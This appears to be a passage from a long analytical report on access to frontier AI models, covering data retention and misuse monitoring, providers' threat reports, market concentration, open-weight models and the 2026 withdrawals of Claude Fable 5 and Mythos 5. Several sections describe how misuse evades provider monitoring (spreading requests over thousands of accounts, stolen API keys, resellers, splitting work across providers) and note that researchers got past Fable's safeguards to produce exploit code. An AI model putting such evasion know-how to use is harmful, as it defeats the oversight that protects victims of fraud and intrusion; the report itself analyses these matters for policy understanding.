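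Zero data retention removes most of what an investigator would want. A classifier checks each request as it arrives, but if it misses one, nobody can go back and read it. A provider that develops a better classifier in May cannot run it on April's requests. Outside tips also become much less useful. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) explains that OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from WhatsApp. If the criminals had used an API account with zero data retention, OpenAI would have had billing and usage records but few or no messages to examine.

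Many of the harms caused by software that processes documents also come to light after the thirty-day retention period. If a rejected job applicant learns three months later that a CV ranker misread her degree, she cannot expect the model provider to still have the request. The developer may be the only company with a record, if it kept one.

### The privacy objection

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for customers who previously had zero data retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attempts to defeat safeguards consist of hundreds of slightly different requests, and that espionage or extortion may become visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when a classifier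 flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Many customers found the data retention requirement unacceptable. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff. A law firm that has promised to keep a client's papers confidential breaks that promise by sending them to a company that could read them, even if it probably never will. The people named in leases and CVs have an even stronger complaint, because nobody asked for their consent.

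Both companies have since moved towards storing the data with the customer. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its software looks for patterns in content that stays on the customer's infrastructure, or that OpenAI stores encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but do not see the text, even when the software flags it. The customer investigates and can choose to share more, for example in an appeal.

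Anthropic followed in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a plan it drew up with more than 100 organisations. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, and flags go to their own staff. The Stack points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, although CX Today's headline suggests that Anthropic gave up the requirement. Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention while it introduces the system in stages. According to its *Covered Models* page, real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic.

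This works well for a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen key, because the bank wants to know about misuse and has staff to investigate it. It works much less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. A fraudulent company will not report itself, so the provider has to use a category and a severity score to decide whether to ban it. These may be enough when the score is extreme, but the base-rate problem makes them a poor basis for deciding doubtful cases.

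The developer of the lease explainer is unlikely to be among the first customers for either system. But Anthropic's retention requirement applies only to its most capable models, and explaining a lease rarely needs one of them. That limit seems reasonable, because storing requests is much easier to justify for a model that can help break into a hospital's network than for a cheap model reading invoices. OpenAI's standard 30-day logs cover both.

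### What the threat reports found

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing these accounts, and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The networks' activities included scams, cyberattacks and covert political campaigns. OpenAI's investigators found that the people involved mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models.

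OpenAI's report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced social media posts about electricity prices and American tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found attracted little or no visible engagement. OpenAI could not establish exactly which organisation one of the groups worked for.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes more serious cases, such as intrusions that stole large amounts of personal data. Its largest numbers are for distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. In February it had attributed 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three other Chinese companies.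 Anthropic has the best access to the evidence, but it also has a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with all four companies.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for trends in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the person's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The number of attack techniques an account used was a weak indicator of its risk, and some of the most dangerous users used an ordinary number. These users stood out because they had the model carry out work inside a victim's network instead of only preparing tools.

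The rise from 33% to 56% may not hold for all attackers. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic picked the September cases because they were the most notable and novel, and it warns that they aren't typical.

The total number of banned accounts is also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier. Misuse may have grown, but detection may also have improved, and one person can open thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic also seems to count more kinds of violation now. Its 2025 page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 page adds breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

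The most important missing number is how much misuse providers fail to find. They could estimate it for some kinds of misuse by paying testers to open accounts and break the rules in agreed ways, then counting how many of those accounts they catch. The share caught, say 60 of 100, would measure the quality of monitoring better than a count of bans, but it would cover only the methods the testers thought of.

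When a provider says it "disrupted" an operation, it usually means that it closed the accounts involved. The people behind them may have moved to another provider the same day.

### What a provider cannot see

One of Anthropic's cases shows that harm can be invisible in any single request. A group of fake dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Users paid to keep talking and did not know that about three-quarters of the profiles were software. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the operators made money, so even a reviewer who read a hundred conversations might have found nothing wrong.

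Spreading requests over many accounts has a similar effect. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A moderately successful app for reading invoices could send that many. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that connect accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation, instead of judging each account alone.

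When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the misuse appears to come from the account holder. Anthropic reports that one political hacker ran a month-long campaign using only other customers' API keys, hiding among their normal traffic. The customer pays for the attacker's requests and could be suspended for them. Small developers are more exposed because they are less likely to check their usage daily. The first sign may be a sudden rise in the bill, so a spending alert is worth the few minutes it takes to set up.

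Resellers hide the user in a different way, so OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get approval. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi and did not know that Anthropic could see some of their confidential material. Anthropic had no relationship with them. Safety identifiers don't help here, because they depend on an honest account holder to assign them.

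People also divide work between providers. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports the same of a Chinese influence operator. Each provider may see only a harmless part of the work, so the companies share some findings with one another and with social media platforms. This sharing works best once one of them is already suspicious.

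Often, no provider's records contain the information needed to identify misuse. A clerk who wants to pay a supplier and a fraudster who wants to write a convincing fake bill can send the invoice reader identical requests to extract the supplier's bank details and payment terms. Storing both requests for 30 days helps only if someone reports the fraud. Careless use is even harder to detect, because a developer who misunderstands tenancy law has no bad intention for a classifier to find.

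### Models that their makers cannot monitor

None of this monitoring applies when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because the model's maker never receives the requests. A hosting company can monitor its own customers, but a person who dislikes its rules can download the model instead. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run open-weight models. Honest users get the same privacy. A housing charity, for example, could run the lease explainer on its own machine without sending tenants' leases to another company.

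Since the maker cannot watch how people use the model, it has to limit what the model can do before releasing it. For example, it can filter material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This may not make the model much worse at hacking, because hacking depends heavily on reading code and finding mistakes in it, which the model also learns from ordinary code.

Anthropic's research on distillation found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities even when the answers contain little about the dangerous subject. Removing ordinary programming from the training data along with hacking material might weaken a model's hacking ability much more, but few developers would then want the model.

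Unlike monitoring, filtering training data doesn't require anyone to store or read customers' documents, raises no false alarms, and remains in effect when the weights are copied elsewhere. But any loss of skill affects people who defend networks as well as those who attack them, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the skill back in.

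## Does broad access spread capability or concentrate it?

Thousands of people can each build an application that explains leases, and all of those applications can run on models from the same three companies and on one company's chips. Broad access can therefore spread the ability to build applications while the supply of models, or of the computing power and capital behind them, remains highly concentrated.

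### Who earns money from applications

Small companies have done well in AI applications. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimate that startups earned 63% of the revenue from AI applications sold to businesses that year, up from 36% the year before. In finance and operations software, where the invoice reader would compete, startups earned 91%, though total revenue there was small. Businesses also bought 76% of their AI tools and built the rest, whereas a year earlier they had built almost half.

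The 63% is probably too high. Menlo leaves out AI features that established companies add to software they already sell, and many accounts departments will get their first invoice reader as a feature of their existing accounting program. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm. They found that 65% of the companies said they preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, and that Microsoft led in business applications. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, finds openings for smaller firms but advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities.

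Low entry costs help a developer's competitors as much as the developer. Someone who spends a month building a good app that explains leases to tenants can expect a competitor to release a similar one within the next month, and the winner may be whichever company already has a million tenants as customers.

### Why models may end up with few suppliers

The economic argument for concentration starts from the fact that models are expensive to make and cheap to run. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year, and at that rate the same bill would reach a trillion dollars in about eight years. A provider pays for training once, however many customers it has, so

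average cost per token = training cost ÷ tokens sold + cost of running the model per token

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run. A provider that sells 100 trillion tokens must charge $11 per million to break even, while one that sells ten times as many can charge $2. The larger provider can also spread the training cost over more industries, because the same model can process invoices, leases and CVs.

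Rising training costs also limit how many providers can survive. In an invented example, providers together have $30 billion a year left from customers' payments after running costs, and each must spend $5 billion a year to keep up with the best models, so the market can support six of them. If the cost of keeping up triples while the $30 billion doubles, the market can support only four. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the money available to cover them will grow faster.

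Korinek and Vipra compare the market with the early days of online platforms, when many companies competed at a loss for years until most gave up and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. AI models have similar economies of scale, and their customers are also slow to switch. But a customer gains almost nothing when others use the same model, whereas a social network is useless without other members. Korinek and Vipra add that a company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, an advantage that platforms lacked. In 2024 they cited Google's report that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, which strengthens this part of the argument.

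Their own forecast has changed, though. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the first version of the same paper, was written when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, and it predicted a highly concentrated market. By November 2024, 16 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition, with prices that barely covered running costs.

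That is good news for developers, but it is consistent with the theory, which predicts fierce competition before most companies give up. A provider whose prices cover only running costs can't pay for training without new investment. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller company, and signed a $650 million licensing deal with it. Amazon and Google made similar deals with two other smaller companies.

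### What developers buy

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on actual purchases. It uses prices and usage from OpenRouter's public pages from July 2023 to December 2025, and company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, up to June 2025. Neither source represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that make apps, and nearly half of their recent usage was for programming. Azure's customers include more large firms, but during the study they chose from a narrow range of models, mostly OpenAI's. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

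Between January and December 2025, the number of models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of organisations that made them rose from 43 to 85. Almost all of the new organisations published their models' weights. The number of organisations that kept their models closed stayed at ten from April onwards, as one would expect from the argument about training costs.

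Prices fell even faster. The cheapest model as good as GPT-4 dropped in price by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Customers used the savings to buy better models, so the average price they paid for a million input tokens stayed near $1 throughout 2025. A customer whose invoice reader already works well doesn't need a better model and can keep the whole saving.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that quality-adjusted prices fell much less, by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Its index covers language models as a whole, while the thousandfold figure tracks the lowest price of meeting one old standard. The OECD also warns that AI agents use far more tokens for each task, so a customer's bill can rise even while prices fall.

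Demirer and colleagues also compared the prices of open-weight and closed models of similar ability. They ran a regression on the prices of 152 AI models, controlling for each one's score on an index of eight tests, its age, its maker and how much text it could handle. Publishing the weights lowered the logarithm of the price by an estimated 2.00, so an open-weight model cost about 13.5% (e^−2.00) as much as a comparable closed one, a discount of nearly 87%. Other versions of the calculation gave discounts between 85% and 91%, and the paper's summary rounds the figure to 90%.

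Open-weight models did not take over despite that discount. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, which contradicts their own chart.) To explain the limited uptake, they suggest that the index may miss real differences in quality, or that customers worry about privacy, support and reputation. Over a third of the executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey preferred closed models, citing how fast they improve, a shortage of AI staff and, more surprisingly, data security.

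For small applications there is a simpler explanation. At 13 cents a question, 10,000 questions to the lease explainer cost $1,300, so an 87% discount would save about $1,130. That would pay a housing adviser for about 19 hours at $60 an hour, and the developer might need most of those hours to check whether the cheaper model's answers were as good.

### How often the leaders change

The leading models and developers change quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

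However, usage shifts more between models than between companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of the main rivals' models hardly fell. Different companies also dominate different kinds of work. Supply was much more concentrated within most categories, such as translation or health, than across OpenRouter as a whole, so a developer with a particular task may have fewer good choices than the long list of models suggests.

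By mid-2025, just over half of firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, down from over 75% two years earlier. Most firms that used several still did more than 90% of their work with one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly trying out other models rather than relying on several at once. But a firm with one application has little reason to run it on two models, and Azure's records don't include what firms buy from Amazon or Google. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies they studied used at least three families of models, though that includes testing.

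Competition between hosts of the same open-weight model is a better sign of how freely customers move. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 1% processes only about 1.1% more tokens. That is a weak response for identical models, even allowing for differences in speed and reliability. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers' own response may be weaker still.

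In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the version that the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published in 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis use only the OpenRouter data. They repeat the findings on prices, open-weight models and turnover, but their summary omits the finding from Azure that most firms concentrate on one model. According to a passage in asator's German-language newsletter *KI ist anders*, they also write that applications "remain in their infancy, except for a few industries".

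Changing models takes only a few lines of code, especially through OpenRouter. Testing the new one takes longer, and how much longer depends on the application. The invoice reader's test set costs only a couple of dollars to run, but the lease explainer's developer needs a person to read the answers. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, reading 200 answers costs $1,000 for every model the developer considers. Developers are therefore most likely to stay with their first provider when their application's mistakes are hardest to detect.

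### How concentrated is the supply of models?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones.

Tully and colleagues estimate that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Aigazine, a site that summarised the report, gives Meta 8%. The index is then

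40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834

The remaining 4% can add at most 16 points. Under the American merger guidelines issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated, and a merger in such a market is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100. The supply of models exceeds both that threshold and the 2,500 in the previous guidelines, from 2010. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares, so one between Google and Meta would add 2 × 21 × 8 = 336 points.

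Menlo ranks Anthropic first and is an investor in it. Andreessen Horowitz, which prominently discloses its investment in OpenAI, ranks OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. Each firm's interests may have influenced its survey, but the two also surveyed different groups. Andreessen Horowitz's survey, by Wang and colleagues, covered only large companies, so it left out startups that make coding tools. Menlo included startups, and it estimates that Anthropic has 54% of the market for coding models.

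The table adds two more sets of shares. Menlo Ventures (2025) published an earlier estimate in mid-2025, based on usage instead of spending. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports the shares that Andreessen Horowitz's respondents expected for 2026. Each range runs from the value if many tiny companies share the remainder to the value if one company holds all of it.

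| Source | Measure | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Usage | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% | 2,131 to 2,300 |
| Tully and colleagues, end of 2025 | Spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%, Meta 8% | 2,834 to 2,850 |
| eMarketer, expected for 2026 | Share of the market | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 3,457 to 3,578 |

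The surveys differ on which company leads, but they show a highly concentrated market. OpenAI's 56% share alone would add 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration.

More neutral figures are hard to find. The OECD says market-share data are difficult to obtain, so it counts competitors instead. The number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and each usually held that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic. A concentrated market can still be competitive if the leaders know that customers can leave. Menlo's estimates suggest that customers do leave, with OpenAI's share falling from 50% in 2023 to 27%.

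### Counting relationships instead of revenue

To map the supply chain, Cen and colleagues began with 36 large model companies, searched Google month by month for news of their deals, and had a language model extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. They tried to check 50 of the results by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, found one error, and could not check the other four because the sources were unavailable.

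The model part of the map contains 1,204 companies. The best-connected 10% hold about 85% of what Cen and colleagues call relationship strength. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the usual 10,000-point scale. That is about what it would be if 28 companies had equal shares.

The result is so far below Menlo's 2,834 because the map counts relationships, not revenue. A hospital's small trial of a chatbot can count as much as a contract worth billions, and a deal the press mentions in twelve different months can count twelve times. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

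The 85% figure also needs caution because the searches started from 36 companies. Those companies were bound to have more recorded relationships than the businesses that turned up only as their customers or partners. Cen and colleagues report that concentration is rising, but only two of their three measures support this. The third, the equivalent number of equal companies, has risen, which means less concentration.

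The map is more useful for comparing parts of the supply chain, since the same bias affects them all. Computing and hardware are the most concentrated part by the map's HHI, at 0.054, which is equivalent to a market of about 18 companies of equal size.

### Chips, data centres and capital

The markets for AI chips and cloud computing are also concentrated. According to the OECD, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that most AI models run on, in 2023. Three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. Nvidia's share alone adds about 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which measures concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage market shares.

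Capital is concentrated too. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Companies have since announced larger plans. For comparison, Tully and colleagues put all business spending on model APIs in 2025 at $12.5 billion.

A new model company usually has to get computing power from a company it wants to compete with. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it, and Microsoft did the same with OpenAI while developing models of its own. Korinek and Vipra note that combining cloud and model businesses can lower prices, because fewer companies add a profit margin. It also lets a cloud company favour its own models or those of its partners.

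Broad access reinforces this concentration. Each new application sends more work to the data centres, and the income helps pay for the next ones.

### Providers that compete with their customers

A model provider can also sell applications. Anthropic supplies models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, and competes with it through its own tool, Claude Code. Cursor still earned $200 million in revenue before it hired its first salesperson for large companies. Tully and colleagues attribute part of its success to letting programmers choose among different companies' models, a choice that a model provider has less reason to offer.

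The lease explainer faces similar competition, because a tenant can upload her lease to a provider's own chatbot. A developer who only forwards the lease and the question can't win on price, because the developer pays the API price for every question while the provider pays only the cost of running the model. A developer who adds local housing law and checks by an adviser offers something the chatbot may not. But a provider can see from the growth of the developer's account that the business is worth entering.

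Providers also decide who gets a new model first. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley. Korinek and Vipra see this as a disadvantage for those companies' competitors, and suggest borrowing from public utility regulation, under which similar customers get similar service at similar prices.

Such a rule would help a small developer whose larger rival gets a discount or early access. But it would be hard to combine with programmes that give powerful cybersecurity models only to vetted customers. A regulator would have to allow safety exceptions, which a provider could also use to favour its business partners.

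### Bans on training rival models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google place restrictions on using their models' output to develop competing models. These restrictions matter because distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, is one of the cheapest ways to catch up with a stronger model.

The providers' safety reason is a serious one, because a copy can have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards or monitoring.

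The competition objection is that a provider can decide what its customers may build. A company that has used Claude Fable 5.2 to read 50,000 pages of invoices might want to train a small model on the results to do the same job more cheaply. A model that can only read invoices poses no obvious danger, but if the company sells it, the provider may consider it a competitor. OpenAI's terms have allowed customers to train models that classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute them. Those terms would let a company train a model to sort its own invoices, but not sell that model to other companies.

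The providers could also be accused of inconsistency, because they trained their models on other people's writing but forbid others to learn from those models. Korinek and Vipra mention the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles, and a study that found 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. The accusation is awkward for the providers whatever the courts decide about copying.

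Providers could address most of the safety concern with a narrower ban that prohibits training general-purpose models or models with dangerous skills, but allows narrow ones like the invoice reader. They have a commercial reason to keep the broad ban, because it also protects their sales. The broad ban mainly restrains honest customers. Anthropic accuses companies of copying Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, even though its terms already prohibited this.

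### How much open-weight models loosen dependence

The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. That gap matters for finding new software flaws or doing original research, but much less for reading documents. An invoice reader that worked well on last year's best closed model could probably use an open-weight model today, if that model passes the developer's tests.

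Most developers don't buy the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models that scored about 0.6 or less on their index, when the best model scored over 0.7. In November 2025, users paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). Users doing legal work evidently considered cheap models good enough, though the data don't show whether they were right.

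Open-weight models also limit what closed providers can charge, even for developers who never switch. The threat of switching is credible only for developers with enough volume. If a provider doubled its price, the lease explainer's developer could test an open-weight alternative for $1,000. At 10,000 questions a year, the increase would add $1,300 to the annual bill, so switching would recover the cost of the test in the first year. At 1,000 questions, it would add $130, too little to justify the test.

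Developers don't always have a choice of hosts for an open-weight model. In late 2025, 137 open-weight models on OpenRouter had only one host, while 14 had at least ten. A developer who picks one of the 137 depends on its host much as a customer of a closed model depends on the provider. However, another company could start hosting the open-weight model, or the developer could rent a computer and run it.

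A company that publishes one model's weights can still keep the next model's private. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, but its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. If the companies that publish weights decided to sell access instead, developers could keep the models they had downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer ones. Developers would also need chips to run the models, and many would rent those from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

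## Who can withdraw access to a model, and what happens to those who depend on it?

A developer who reaches a model through an API can lose it without having done anything wrong. The provider may retire the model, want the capacity for another customer, or be ordered by a government to cut off access. An application that uses the model to read invoices, for example, would then stop working even though its code hadn't changed, because every request to the model would return an error.

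### How access ends

Every developer should expect to lose access to a model eventually, because providers retire old models to free hardware for newer ones. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI often gives several months' notice, but in March 2023 it gave users of its Codex programming models three days. It then kept Codex available to approved researchers, some of whom needed it to repeat published experiments.

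A provider can also keep a model running but change its price or the number of requests it accepts. In June 2025, Google doubled the input price of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 15 to 30 cents per million tokens when the model left its preview stage. For the lease explainer, that would have raised the cost of reading a 60,000-token lease from 0.9 to 1.8 cents, which hardly matters. A lower limit on requests per minute could do more harm, because tenants would have to wait or get no answer.

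Providers sometimes withdraw access for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a popular coding tool, had to its Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers. Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other hosts and let users supply their own Anthropic keys. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf.

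The table shows how these cases differ for a developer.

| What happens | Who decides | Notice | What usually still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model retired | Provider | Usually weeks or months | The provider's newer models |
| Price or limits changed | Provider | Varies | The same model, at a higher cost or lower volume |
| Account suspended | Provider | Often seven days at OpenAI, sometimes none | Other providers |
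| Access cut for business reasons | Provider | Under five days for Windsurf | Other providers, and perhaps other hosts |
| Order against a model | Government | None in June 2026 | The provider's other models |
| Order against a provider | Government | None to six months in 2026 | Other providers |

### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not yet finished it.

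According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June ordering the company to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

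Checking account holders' passports would not have solved this problem. The lease explainer's developer may be American but doesn't know each tenant's nationality, and asking would put many tenants off. An order that depends on who the end users are is therefore likely to shut down applications even when nearly all their users are permitted.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed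 an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models did not already pose (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic says that the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence, so the public has heard the technical case mostly from the order's critics.

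On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Fable stayed offline, even though it was the version with more safeguards, because officials could examine a short list of organisations but not Fable's users.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models the same day, and at the government's request offered them only to a small group of partners. O'Brien wrote that the group had roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them more cautiously as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI objected to making this a lasting arrangement, because it kept the best tools from developers and network defenders.

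The government lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July to users of Anthropic's own services worldwide. OpenAI began the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after what Quartz (2026) called "weeks of restricted access". The Commerce Department had approved the release after further tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The technology news site The Decoder noted that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models.

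### What application developers experienced

There is much more public information about the order than about which applications broke. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that, 18 days after the model disappeared, developers were eagerly awaiting its return. Fable had been on sale for only three days before it disappeared, so few careful developers could have tested it and moved a finished product to it. If the government had withdrawn a model that businesses had used for a year, the damage would have been far greater.

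Developers also had to find out whether they were affected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, aliases (general names), routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to Fable or Mythos. A developer who used an alias for the newest Claude model, or whose router selected models automatically, could have been using Fable without choosing to.

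Fable was also slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said it would notify users when a request was blocked and send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Customers who reached Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer for it, so buying the model from a cloud company did not protect them from the order.

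A tool that reads invoices would seldom trigger a cybersecurity classifier, but one that reads security reports might do so every day. The security tool's developer would then get some answers from Opus 4.8 and others from Fable, and would need to test both models and record which one answered each request.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American military's dispute with Anthropic began with the Pentagon's fear of this kind of dependence. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what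 AI could do in surveillance.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon made it formal in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court.

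Anthropic won in California on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

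The order contains unusually detailed evidence of what a provider can do to a customer. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems or to a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

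The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in its critical analysis, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so the possibility that Anthropic might make such changes was enough.

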